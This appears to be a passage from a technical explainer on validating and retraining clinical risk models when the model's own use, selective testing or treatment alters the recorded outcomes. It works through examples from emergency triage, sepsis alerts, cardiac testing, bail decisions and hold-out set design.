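*Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) provides a method for such a test. The method creates a validation dataset in which everyone appears to follow the same course of care. It ends each patient's follow-up when they depart from that course, a step called artificial censoring, and then weights the remaining patients to represent those who departed. The usual measures of calibration and ranking, calculated with these weights, then estimate how the predictions would perform if everyone had followed that course.

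One model, applied to 43,190 people on the American liver waiting list, predicted an average three-year risk of death, or of removal because of worsening health, of 54% without a transplant and 12% with one. Both averages were close to the estimated risks, with ratios of estimated to predicted risk of 0.98 and 1.06 respectively. The c-index was 0.75 without a transplant but only 0.56 with one, which means the model ranked people by their risk after a transplant barely better than chance.

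A simpler check compares the predictions with the outcomes of people who happened to follow the course in question. Keogh and van Geloven found in simulations that this check made a correct model of untreated risk look badly calibrated. When they deliberately broke the conditions, for instance by leaving out a confounder, the weighted measures were also biased, but less than the simpler check in 58 of 64 comparisons.

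The same method could test the department's prediction for a two-hour wait. If a doctor saw a patient after only 40 minutes, analysts would end that patient's follow-up at that point and give more weight to similar patients who were still waiting. The weights would have to use vital signs taken during the wait, because staff call in patients who get worse in the waiting room.

Different calculations can give different results even with the same weights. When Sperrin and colleagues validated their model of cardiovascular risk under statins and blood pressure drugs, they estimated the average gap between predicted and actual risk in three ways. For men, one estimate was 3.9 percentage points and the other two were 1.0. The researchers also warn that overlap may be too weak for some patients.

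### Correcting for an earlier model

Analysts may instead want to retrain a model to predict risk under usual care, without a model in use. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) proves that inputs and outcomes collected while a model is in use are not enough to determine this risk. Two hospitals with identical records could have different outcomes if they switched the model off.

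Their solution needs data on the steps between the score and the outcome. Let Z be a set of variables through which the model has its whole effect, together with anything that influences both those variables and the outcome. In the running example, Z is whether the patient goes in early, together with severity. Then

risk without the model = sum over z of P(Y = 1 | X, z, model in use) × P(z | X, model not in use)

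The first factor comes from current records. The second is the care that staff would give without the score, and Boeken and colleagues suggest asking staff about it. A nurse notes the priority she would give a patient before seeing the score, then proceeds as usual, so the hospital doesn't have to switch the model off.

Suppose these notes show that, without the score, nurses would have sent in 60 of the 100 severe patients early and 20 of the 100 mild ones. The risk without the model is then 60% × 20% + 40% × 50% = 32% for severe patients and 20% × 4% + 80% × 10% = 8.8% for mild ones, an average of 20.4%. Naive retraining would give the recorded rate, 15%. The corrected average is below 30% because nurses would have spotted many of the severe patients themselves.

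When there are many variables, analysts use regression models instead of the sums. They first fit a model to the outcome, using X and Z. They use it to predict an outcome for each patient with a noted intention, then fit a second model to those predictions, using X alone. The second model can therefore score patients before anyone has decided on their priority.

The same approach can estimate the effect of an updated model before its release. Staff see the new scores for a sample of patients and say what they would do, and the first regression predicts the outcomes. In Boeken and colleagues' simulation, the original model lowered the rate of bad outcomes by 47 percentage points. The estimate showed in advance that a naively retrained model would raise that rate by the same amount.

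That simulation is an easier test of the method than a hospital would be. Everyone above the model's threshold receives the protective action and nobody below it does, so treated and untreated cases do not overlap in predicted risk. The method estimates what would happen to high-risk cases without the action by extending a curve fitted to low-risk ones, which works only because the simulated risk follows that kind of curve. The method also assumes that one case's prediction does not affect another's outcome. A nurse's stated intention may also differ from what she would do on a busy night.

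### Prompt and late responses to a sepsis alert

TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University that asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each warning. A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues covered five hospitals where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. The study examined 6,877 patients whose sepsis TREWS detected before they had received antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for recorded differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

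Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rate this comparison at serious risk of bias from confounding, because nobody assigned the response times. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the signs of sepsis are clear, and patients with unclear signs may do worse regardless of response time. A short-staffed ward may confirm alerts late and also give worse care in other ways. Both patterns would exaggerate the benefit of responding quickly. Clinicians may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would hide some of that benefit. Adjustment accounts for these differences only as far as the records capture them.

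*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the evidence for TREWS as a prospective multisite trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality. But even without confounding, the comparison would show the benefit of responding promptly to an alert, not the benefit of having the alert, because clinicians might have recognised many of these patients just as quickly without it.

### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

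Analysts can ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. One common measure is the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1 (or 1 divided by the ratio, if it is below 1),

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The TREWS reduction of 18.7% is a risk ratio of 0.813, and 1/0.813 = 1.23, so the E-value is about 1.8. A confounder could explain away the whole association if its risk ratios with both response time and death were about 1.8, beyond the variables already adjusted for. Risk ratios of 1.4 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. How clearly a patient shows the signs of sepsis could plausibly be that strong a confounder, so the result is suggestive but could be due to confounding.

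A department can also vary its assumption directly. Suppose severity is unrecorded in the running example. The 60 patients who waited had a risk of 16.7%, but the department doesn't know what risk the 140 who went in early would have had if they had waited. Let k be that risk divided by 16.7%.

| k | Estimated risk if all 200 had waited |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 28.3% |
| 3 | 40.0% |

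The true value of k is 2.1, which gives 30%. Experienced nurses could suggest a plausible range for k, and records from before launch could narrow that range if little else has changed.

Calculating bounds doesn't require a guess about k. Anywhere from none to all of the 140 would have deteriorated if they had waited. Adding the 10 recorded deteriorations among those who did wait puts the risk under late care between 10/200 and 150/200, or 5% and 75%. By the same reasoning, the risk under early care is between 10% and 40%.

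Modest assumptions narrow these ranges. If early care never harms anyone, the 20 patients who deteriorated despite early care would also have deteriorated after waiting, which raises the lower limit for late care to 15%. The 50 patients who waited and stayed well would also have stayed well with early care, which lowers the upper limit for early care to 15%. The department would then know the risk under early care to within 5 percentage points without any record of severity.

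If nurses also tend to send in higher-risk patients first, the raw difference of 2.4 points is a minimum for the average benefit of early care. This minimum is well below the true benefit of 18 points, but establishing it doesn't require the analysts to have measured everything the nurses saw. The same argument doesn't work for the TREWS comparison, because it is unclear whether prompt responses went to patients at higher or lower risk.

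Bounds also show how much information about late care a department loses when staff always follow the flag. If staff see all 200 flagged patients early and 24 deteriorate, the risk under early care is exactly 12%. The risk under late care could be anything from 12% to 100%, even assuming that early care never harms.

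## Learning when only some patients are tested

The methods above need a recorded outcome for every patient, even if it is the outcome of only one kind of care. For many diagnoses, these records are incomplete because a hospital learns whether a patient had the disease only if someone ordered a test. These selective labels become more selective when staff use a triage model's score to decide whom to test.

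Suppose a department sees 10,000 patients a year whose symptoms could mean a heart attack, which only a blood test can confirm. Doctors test all 2,000 patients the model flags. They also test 1,000 of the other 8,000 because something about them looks worrying.

| | Patients | Heart attacks | Does the hospital know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and tested | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | Yes |
| Not flagged but tested | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | Yes |
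| Neither flagged nor tested | 7,000 | 140 (2%) | No |

The model's sensitivity is 80% (400 out of 500) among tested patients, but its true sensitivity is about 63% (400 out of 640). The next model can learn from false alarms, because flagged patients get tested, but not from most misses, because nobody tests those patients.

Over several updates, testing of a whole group can dwindle toward zero. Suppose 10% of patients with diabetes and no chest pain are having a heart attack, and the first model predicts this correctly. Doctors test a share of the group equal to five times the predicted risk, so they test 50% and find half of the heart attacks. If the database stores "no test" as "no heart attack", the recorded risk is 5%. The next model predicts 5%, so doctors test a quarter of the group, and the recorded risk falls to 2.5%. This is a self-fulfilling loop in which a predicted risk of z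 leads to a recorded risk of h(z) = 0.5z, and its only fixed point is zero. If the group's true risk were 20% and the first model predicted it correctly, doctors would test everyone and the recorded risk would stay at 20%. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, warn of the same loop, in which a model learns from earlier decisions not to test and then reinforces them.

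Leaving untested patients out of the training data can also go wrong. The convergence theorem for repeated retraining assumes that analysts see everyone's label. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining only on cases the model selected can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. In their example, everyone has a positive label and the model changes nobody's outcome. The model has one parameter, which raises the prediction for one group as it lowers the prediction for the other. Nine in ten people belong to the group it scores low. With all the labels, the best available model would score both groups alike. Retraining on only the one in ten it selected pushes the two groups' scores as far apart as the model allows.

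### Missing labels and altered labels

If nobody tests a patient for a heart attack, the label is missing, though a test would have shown whether the patient had one. If treatment prevents a death, it alters the label, as in any masked deterioration. More testing fills in missing labels, but it can't show whether a treated patient would have died without treatment.

One triage decision often leaves some labels missing and alters others. A flagged patient gets a test, which supplies the diagnosis, and then treatment, which may prevent death. An unflagged patient has no recorded diagnosis, but their later outcome shows how the disease progresses without treatment. Missing labels are therefore the main problem for a model trained to predict the diagnosis, while altered labels are the main problem for one trained to predict death.

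### From diagnostic studies to bail hearings

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have long called the problem of missing labels verification bias. A patient with an abnormal exercise test usually has an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, while one with a normal result usually doesn't. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and another found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

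Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer screening programme for 500 people:

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
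| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those who had no biopsy as in those who had one. Under that assumption, sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and specificity is 350/383, or 91%, so the uncorrected figures greatly overstate the scan's sensitivity and understate its specificity.

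The correction is valid only if nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. That is plausible in a strict screening programme, but less so where experienced people decide case by case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its current name in machine learning and focused on this harder case. Its main example is bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial, and the judge may have noticed things that the data don't include.

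In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. Their model had an AUROC of 0.707 among released defendants, but they point out that this figure can't show whether the model would make better decisions than judges. However, the only missing outcomes are what jailed defendants would have done if released. We know what would have happened if a released defendant had been jailed, because jail prevents a failure to appear. Similarly, a hospital's records show which diagnoses it would have missed by ordering fewer tests, but not which it would have made by ordering more.

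### Heart attacks that an ECG does not show

Missing labels can reverse a model's ranking of patients as well as make it less accurate. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found such a reversal for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. The term covers heart attacks and unstable angina, in which blood flow falls but a blood test detects no dead muscle. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), while others can occur with a normal one. A firm diagnosis requires catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries, and they do this only for selected patients.

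The researchers trained three ECG models on emergency visits at an American hospital that led to catheterisation within 10 days. The models predicted whether the patient then received a stent or bypass surgery, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The AUROCs for major cardiac events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

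The explanation starts with the reasons for testing. Suppose 5% of patients with a normal ECG have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show. They tend to have worrying symptoms, so doctors test 90% of them but only 10% of the other patients with a normal ECG. By Bayes' rule, the share with the disease is

- among the tested: (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%
- among the untested: (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.6%

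Now suppose that 20% of patients with an abnormal ECG have either form of the disease, and that doctors test 90% of them whatever their symptoms. The table shows 1,000 patients of each kind.

| | Disease among all | Disease among the tested | Disease among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 5% | 45 of 140 (32%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 20% | 180 of 900 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

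A model trained on tested patients, with the ECG as its only input, gives normal ECGs a risk of 32% and abnormal ones a risk of 20%. It is perfectly calibrated among tested patients, with an AUROC of 0.54. Its AUROC among untested patients is 0.14, because it ranks normal ECGs as riskier when abnormal ones carry the higher risk in that group.

In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, the reversal occurred only when testing was selective and some patients had a form of the disease that didn't show in the model's inputs. When symptoms strongly determined who was tested, the AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once that form made up about 35–40% of cases.

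To see whether real diseases follow this pattern, the researchers trained separate models on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had an angiogram, and applied them to the untested American visits:

| Disease the model learned to predict | AUROC for cardiac events among the untested |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a fully blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |

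The first of these models learned to detect a condition that usually shows on the ECG, and the second learned to detect one that often doesn't. The third combined the two signals. Among untested patients, those it scored lowest and those it scored highest both had many events. About 70% of its positive labels in Chongqing were unstable angina.

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for the missing diagnosis. Missed disease doesn't always lead to an event within 30 days, and events have other causes. An event followed 12.7% of the untested visits, a high rate for patients whom doctors chose not to test. Doctors may have recognised some of these heart attacks but thought the patient too frail for catheterisation.

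The main comparison changes both the patients and the outcome, which switches from a stent or bypass to a cardiac event. For the unstable angina model, the researchers report the AUROC for cardiac events in both groups. It was already 0.402 among catheterised patients, so about half of the shortfall below 0.5 among untested patients doesn't come from the change in patients. The label may explain part of this. Patients without unstable angina include those with heart attacks, so a model that learns to pick out unstable angina learns to give heart attacks low scores.

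These doubts weaken the explanation more than the warning. The three models trained on catheterised patients also ranked untested patients' risk of death worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.387 to 0.442. A hospital using them to choose whom to test could not have detected this from their accuracy among tested patients. Schubert and colleagues recommend either training the model to predict something its inputs can reveal, such as a blocked artery, or also giving it the symptoms and blood results that prompt testing.

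### Counting untested patients as negative

The simplest way to fill in missing labels is to assume that untested patients don't have the disease. Many sepsis models do this because their definition of sepsis requires laboratory results. Chang and colleagues explain that this approach is attractive because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small share of patients who get a test.

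The method assumes that doctors test everyone who has the disease. In the heart attack example, it estimates the risk among unflagged patients at 100 out of 8,000, or 1.3%, when the true figure is 3%. The error does the most harm when doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Chang and colleagues call this undertesting and cite biased cardiac evaluation of women as an example. Undertesting can make the model less accurate for one group than for another, unless the groups have the same mix of inputs and the same risk for given inputs. A department can look for warning signs by comparing testing rates between groups of patients with similar scores.

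*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests a more cautious version, which fills in missing labels only where experts consistently make the same decision. A hospital would count untested patients as negative only if nearly every doctor would leave them untested. Some of these labels will still be wrong if the doctors all miss the same kind of case.

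### Reweighting the tested patients

Inverse probability weighting can also correct for missing labels, using the probability of being tested instead of the probability of waiting. The Begg and Greenes correction is the simplest case. It works if the data include everything that influenced both the decision to test and the presence of disease.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model with a true sensitivity of 75%. Its sensitivity among labelled patients was 63% when patients who were hard to classify were more likely to have labels, and 85% when patients who were easy to classify were more likely to have them. Weighting each labelled patient by the inverse of their true chance of having a label gave 75% in both cases.

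In practice, whether a patient is tested often depends on something unrecorded. In the heart attack example, doctors picked out the unflagged patients who looked worrying, and the database doesn't show who those were. The correction therefore treats the 1,000 unflagged patients who had a test as representative of all 8,000 and counts each as eight. Their 100 heart attacks become 800, and the estimated sensitivity is 400/1,200, or 33%. This is about as far below the truth as the uncorrected 80% is above it, or further.

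Schubert and colleagues tried weighting in their simulation too. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUROC among untested patients at 0.378, but also using the clinical sign behind the doctors' decisions raised it to 0.638. Training only on the detectable form of the disease gave the same AUROC without weights, although the model's risk estimates were too low because they left out the undetectable form.

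De-Arteaga and colleagues add that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced who was tested. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the data contain no test results from similar patients to give extra weight to.

Corrected estimates can also depend heavily on a few test results. In Cronin and Vickers' screening example, the 40 biopsies after a normal scan represent 400 patients. They found five cancers, giving a corrected sensitivity of 57%. Finding one would have given 87%, and finding none 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had their diagnosis checked. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimate usually fell anywhere between 0.58 and 0.86. A study that checked everyone would need about 100 people for the same precision. A good triage model creates the same problem, because few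 low-scoring patients are tested and very few of those have the disease.

### Comparing doctors who test more and less

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, avoids guessing at missing labels by using differences between decision-makers. In court, it starts with the most lenient judge, who releases the most defendants and so produces the most labels. The equivalent in a hospital is the doctor who orders the most tests. The steps are:

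1. Find doctors who see similar patients but test different shares of them.
2. Take the tested patients of the doctor who tests most, and rank them by the model's score.
3. Drop those with the lowest scores until the number of tests matches that of a doctor who tests less.
4. Compare how many cases the model and that doctor find.

Suppose two doctors each see 500 patients. Doctor A tests 200 and finds 30 heart attacks, while Doctor B tests 100 and finds 18. Of Doctor A's 200 tested patients, the 100 the model scores highest include 26 of the heart attacks. Testing only those 100 would therefore find eight more heart attacks than Doctor B found with the same number of tests. The comparison uses only known labels, because the model only removes tests that Doctor A ordered. With so few patients, the difference could still be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5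 fewer heart attacks to 21 more.

Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar comparison between groups of New York judges. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, and 9.9% fewer defendants failed to appear in court. Jailing the same number of extra people from among those the lenient group released, starting with those at highest predicted risk under the model, would have cut failures to appear by 20.1%. The researchers also estimated that using the model could cut failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people overall. This estimate is less secure because following the model would mean releasing some people whom judges jailed, and their behaviour has to be guessed from similar defendants.

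Contraction assumes that chance decides which doctor a patient sees. This is plausible if patients go to whichever doctor is free, but not if senior doctors take the sickest. The result also measures the combined performance of Doctor A and the model. If Doctor A is unusually good at spotting patients who don't need a test, the model may do worse on patients Doctor A hasn't screened first. The method can't evaluate a policy of testing more patients than Doctor A does, because we don't know what tests would have shown for the 300 patients Doctor A didn't test.

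*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead uses the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, as the Norwegian study of waits did with crowding. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives such evaluations a firmer statistical basis.

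### Using outcomes that exist for everyone

Hospitals can often find out later whether an untested patient died or returned with a heart attack. An early study that used such follow-up was PIOPED, which evaluated lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal scan, but only 57 of them had an angiogram. The researchers checked the other 74 for signs of an embolism during follow-up.

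This method assumes that missed disease becomes apparent in time and that few other conditions look like it. A small clot might dissolve without symptoms, and the patient would count as healthy. Sensitivity and specificity both look too high when patients with positive results get a better test than those with negative results.

When the disease is rare, deaths and return visits from other causes can outnumber those from missed cases. Suppose a quarter of the 140 untested patients with heart attacks die or return within 30 days, and so do 1% of the 6,860 other untested patients. There would be 35 events from missed heart attacks and 69 from other causes. A model could therefore predict these events well by recognising frail patients and still be poor at finding missed heart attacks.

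Follow-up data also have some labels that are missing and others that treatment has changed. Doctors treat the heart attacks they find, so a tested patient may have fewer later events than an untested patient with the same disease. Analysts should report results for tested and untested patients separately, as Schubert and colleagues did.

### Setting bounds

We can also bound a model's performance when labels are missing. In the heart attack example, none, some or all of the 7,000 untested patients might have had a heart attack, so the model's sensitivity is between 5% (400/7,500) and 80% (400/500).

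That range is too wide to be useful, but doctors may be willing to say that they test the more worrying patients first. The risk among untested patients would then be at most 10%, the risk among unflagged patients who were tested. There would be between 100 and 800 heart attacks among all unflagged patients, so the sensitivity would be between 33% and 80%. The corrected and uncorrected estimates are the two ends of this range.

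*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops estimators of such bounds for models with many inputs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only bounds when decision-makers act on information missing from the data, but it obtains exact estimates when the recorded inputs explain who is tested and every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.

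Valdrighi and colleagues use bounds to train a model. For each patient without a label, they specify a range for the risk and penalise the model as if the least favourable value in that range were true. They prove that after one retraining, the distance from the model that complete labels would give is at most

(R/γ) × average over all patients of (width of the range if the label is missing, 0 if not)

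Here R is the largest size of a patient's inputs and γ measures how firmly the data determine the model's parameters. In the heart attack example, 70% of labels are missing. If the range for the missing risks is 0 to 100%, the average width across all patients is 0.7. A range of 0 to 10% reduces it to 0.07. In the researchers' lending simulation, the method came close to retraining with complete labels. The guarantee no longer holds if the range excludes the true risk, so analysts shouldn't narrow the range just to get a better result.

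### Testing some low scorers at random

The most reliable solution is to test a random sample of the patients who would otherwise go untested. Suppose the department tests 10% of the 7,000 and finds 14 heart attacks among those 700 patients. Each counts as ten, which gives the true total of 140 and a sensitivity of 63%. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 69%, much narrower than the bounds. The analysts don't need to know why doctors tested the other 1,000 unflagged patients, because the department set the probability of testing for the rest.

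The chance of a test can vary with the score. A department might test 20% of patients just below the threshold and 5% of those with the lowest scores, then count each tested patient as five patients in the first group and as twenty in the second. Every group should have some chance of being tested, or it will again be missing from the evidence. Staff also have to test every patient selected at random. If they skip patients who look well, the sample is no longer random.

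In this example the extra tests also find one missed heart attack for every 50 patients. That may be enough to justify a blood test, but catheterisation can injure the patient and would be hard to justify at that rate. Random catheterisation would therefore have to be limited to patients for whom doctors are undecided.

Corbin and colleagues studied the reverse arrangement, in which a model advises doctors to skip blood tests whose results it can predict with confidence. If doctors follow the advice, only the cases that are hard to predict still produce labels, so the model appears to get worse. In simulations with Stanford records for three common tests, the apparent AUROC was up to 20% too low, which might persuade a hospital to switch off a model that works. They propose suppressing a random 5% of the alerts, so that doctors order those tests as usual, and counting each resulting label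 20 times. This recovered the true AUROC on average. Analysts must leave out tests that doctors ordered against an alert, because doctors did not choose those patients at random.

### Asking experts about outcomes nobody saw

No test can reveal an outcome that a treatment decision has prevented. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the cardiac arrest records from Elmer and colleagues' study. For 1,429 of the 2,497 comatose patients, withdrawal of life support or a further complication left it unknown whether they would have recovered. The researchers therefore treat these patients' recorded outcomes, which are altered labels, as missing.

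They instead use the experts' estimates from the earlier study. Three to five experts reviewed each case and chose one of seven categories, from no chance of recovery to more than 50%. The researchers gave most categories the highest probability in their range, so "up to 1%" became 1%, and then averaged the experts' answers.

They then trained a neural network on nine clinical facts, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. Its loss has two parts:

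total loss = error on known outcomes + λ × average squared gap from the experts' estimates

A larger λ makes the model agree more closely with the experts. A second setting counts each known poor outcome several times, which also lowers the predicted chances of recovery. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Average squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
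|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of both settings | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of both settings | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUROC alone shows no difference between the models. The third model agrees closely with the experts, but its squared error on known outcomes is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose openly between the two kinds of accuracy. However, part of the third model's error comes from its settings, which counted each known poor outcome 32 times.

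Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered (726 of 1,068). If none of the other patients could have recovered, the rate for all 2,497 would be 29%. A model meant for every patient on arrival should therefore predict an average recovery rate of at least 29% and, if the experts are roughly right, not much more. The model trained only on known outcomes learned from patients who recovered at more than twice that rate.

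The experts may be wrong, and they may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment. Their opinions are also expensive. A hospital could still collect them for a small sample of cases and use them to check whether a model trained on patients with known outcomes gives implausible predictions for the others.

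## Withholding or randomising the score

A department can control who sees the score, and it can also choose low scorers at random for testing. The model doesn't influence the resulting records, and analysts don't have to assume that they measured everything the nurses saw.

### A silent period before launch

During a silent period, the model scores every patient but staff don't see the scores. This is the easiest place to start, because the hospital has to connect the model to its live records anyway. Analysts can compare the stored scores directly with the outcomes, which reflect the risk under usual care without the model, P(Y(no model) = 1).

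Models often do worse in this test than on old records. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for running researchers' models inside Stanford's medical records. Twelve models ran silently for five weeks, each predicting whether a laboratory result would be abnormal. Every model's AUROC was lower than on past data, by 1 to 8 percentage points. Nobody saw the scores, so the models' own effect can't explain the drop. Likely causes include drift and archived data that had not reached the live system when the model ran. A hospital that skipped the silent period and saw the same drop after launch might attribute it to masked deterioration.

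The computing for those five weeks cost less than $300, not counting staff time. The delay is a larger drawback. In the running example, a silent quarter leads to 20 deteriorations that the model would have prevented, although the department can't know this in advance.

The records also go out of date, because after five years they describe earlier patients and treatments. The department could hide the scores again for a few months, but by then experienced nurses may judge patients much as the model does. Running a new version silently while staff follow the old one doesn't help either, because the old version still shapes the outcomes.

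### Hold-out sets

To create a hold-out set, software continually picks a few patients at random and hides their scores. Staff treat these patients as they would without the model, and analysts train the next model on them alone. As with a silent period, the target is the risk under usual care without the model, but a hold-out set runs indefinitely, so its records are recent.

Liley and colleagues proposed using a hold-out set in 2021 and noted that it resembles a clinical trial. Comparing the hold-out set with everyone else also measures the model's effect on outcomes, which Ansari and colleagues' accuracy correction requires.

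Patients whose scores are withheld have to be chosen at random. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) warn against using patients who received a score but no treatment as a ready-made hold-out set, because staff chose not to treat them. Staff may also learn which patients the model tends to flag and apply that knowledge to patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this, because a lasting change in how staff work becomes part of usual care.

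### Why withholding individual scores misleads in a queue

A patient without a score joins the ordinary queue, behind everyone the model flags. In the earlier queueing example, patients wait 40 minutes on average when they are seen in order of arrival, but unflagged patients wait almost 48 minutes when flagged patients go first. A patient whose score is withheld therefore waits longer on average than they would if the department had no model.

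Suppose the department in the running example withholds the scores of a few patients, too few to change the queue noticeably. Those without the warning sign have a 7% risk, like other unflagged patients. Those with the sign would have a 30% risk if patients were seen in order of arrival, and suppose the extra wait raises this to 35%.

| | No model in the department | Score withheld from a few patients | Score shown |
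|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 30% | 35% | 12% |
| No warning sign | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| All patients | 10% | 12.6% | 8% |

A model trained on the withheld patients learns 35% and 7% instead of 30% and 5%. Comparing these patients with the others suggests that the model lowers the risk of deterioration by 4.6 percentage points, more than twice the true 2 points. A larger hold-out set of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave most of this error.

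The comparison can even make a harmful model look helpful. If early care lowered the risk of flagged patients only to 28%, the overall rate with the model would be 11.2%, which is worse than the 10% without it but still lower than the 12.6% among patients whose scores were withheld. Nurses will move some very sick patients forward on their own judgment, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

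Randomising individual patients gives a correct estimate of how much a flag helps one patient when the rest of the queue stays the same. If the department records each wait, these patients' data also help to estimate risk at each waiting time.

### Randomising wards, shifts or sites

To learn about care without the model, a department has to withhold the scores of everyone who shares a queue. It might hide all scores in randomly chosen weeks, or a group of hospitals might hide them at randomly chosen sites. While scores are hidden, nobody is flagged, so nobody waits longer because of another patient's flag. The comparison then uses the correct figures, 10% and 8%, and includes the harm from longer waits.

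The units being randomised must be separate enough that using the score in one has little effect on patients in another. A shift that starts with a full waiting room begins with the order set during the previous shift. Weeks are therefore better than shifts, and analysts can leave out everyone who arrives in the first few hours after a switch. Wards have their own nurses but may share doctors and intensive care beds. Separate hospitals influence each other least, but there are few of them, and if the one without scores happens to treat older patients, collecting more records won't correct the imbalance. Alternating between using and withholding scores at the same hospital avoids this problem.

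Larger units also provide less information per patient, because patients in the same crowded week tend to do well or badly together. The usual correction multiplies the required number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of patients in each unit and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 2. Detecting the rise from 5% to 7% among unflagged patients would then take about 4,400 patients with the model and 4,400 without, instead of 2,200 of each.

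### How large a hold-out set should be

A small hold-out set produces an inaccurate new model, while a large one deprives many patients of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the trade-off as a sum. Let N be the number of patients between updates and n the number withheld. Each withheld patient has k₁ extra expected deteriorations compared with having an ideal score. Each remaining patient has k₂(n), because a model trained on n patients is imperfect. Then

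total extra deteriorations = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

The patients whose scores are withheld belong to one period and those who use the new model belong to the next, but the formula treats the two periods as the same size.

Take 100,000 patients and let k₁ be 0.02, which is the average benefit of the model in the running example. Let k₂(n) be 1/n, so that a model trained on 1,000 patients causes one extra deterioration per 1,000 patients who use it. The total is

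0.02n + (100,000 − n)/n = 0.02n + 100,000/n − 1

Its slope is 0.02 − 100,000/n², which is zero when n = √(100,000/0.02), or about 2,240.

| Patients withheld | Extra deteriorations among them | Extra among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 199 | 209 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 99 | 119 |
| 2,240 | 45 | 44 | 88 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 19 | 119 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 9 | 209 |

At the best hold-out size, each group has about 45 extra deteriorations, for a total of 88. The exact size matters little, since any size from 1,500 to 3,300 adds fewer than eight to that total. The total is small next to the 2,000 deteriorations that an ideal score would prevent among 100,000 patients. Naive retraining would do more harm than the hold-out set if it lost even 5% of that benefit.

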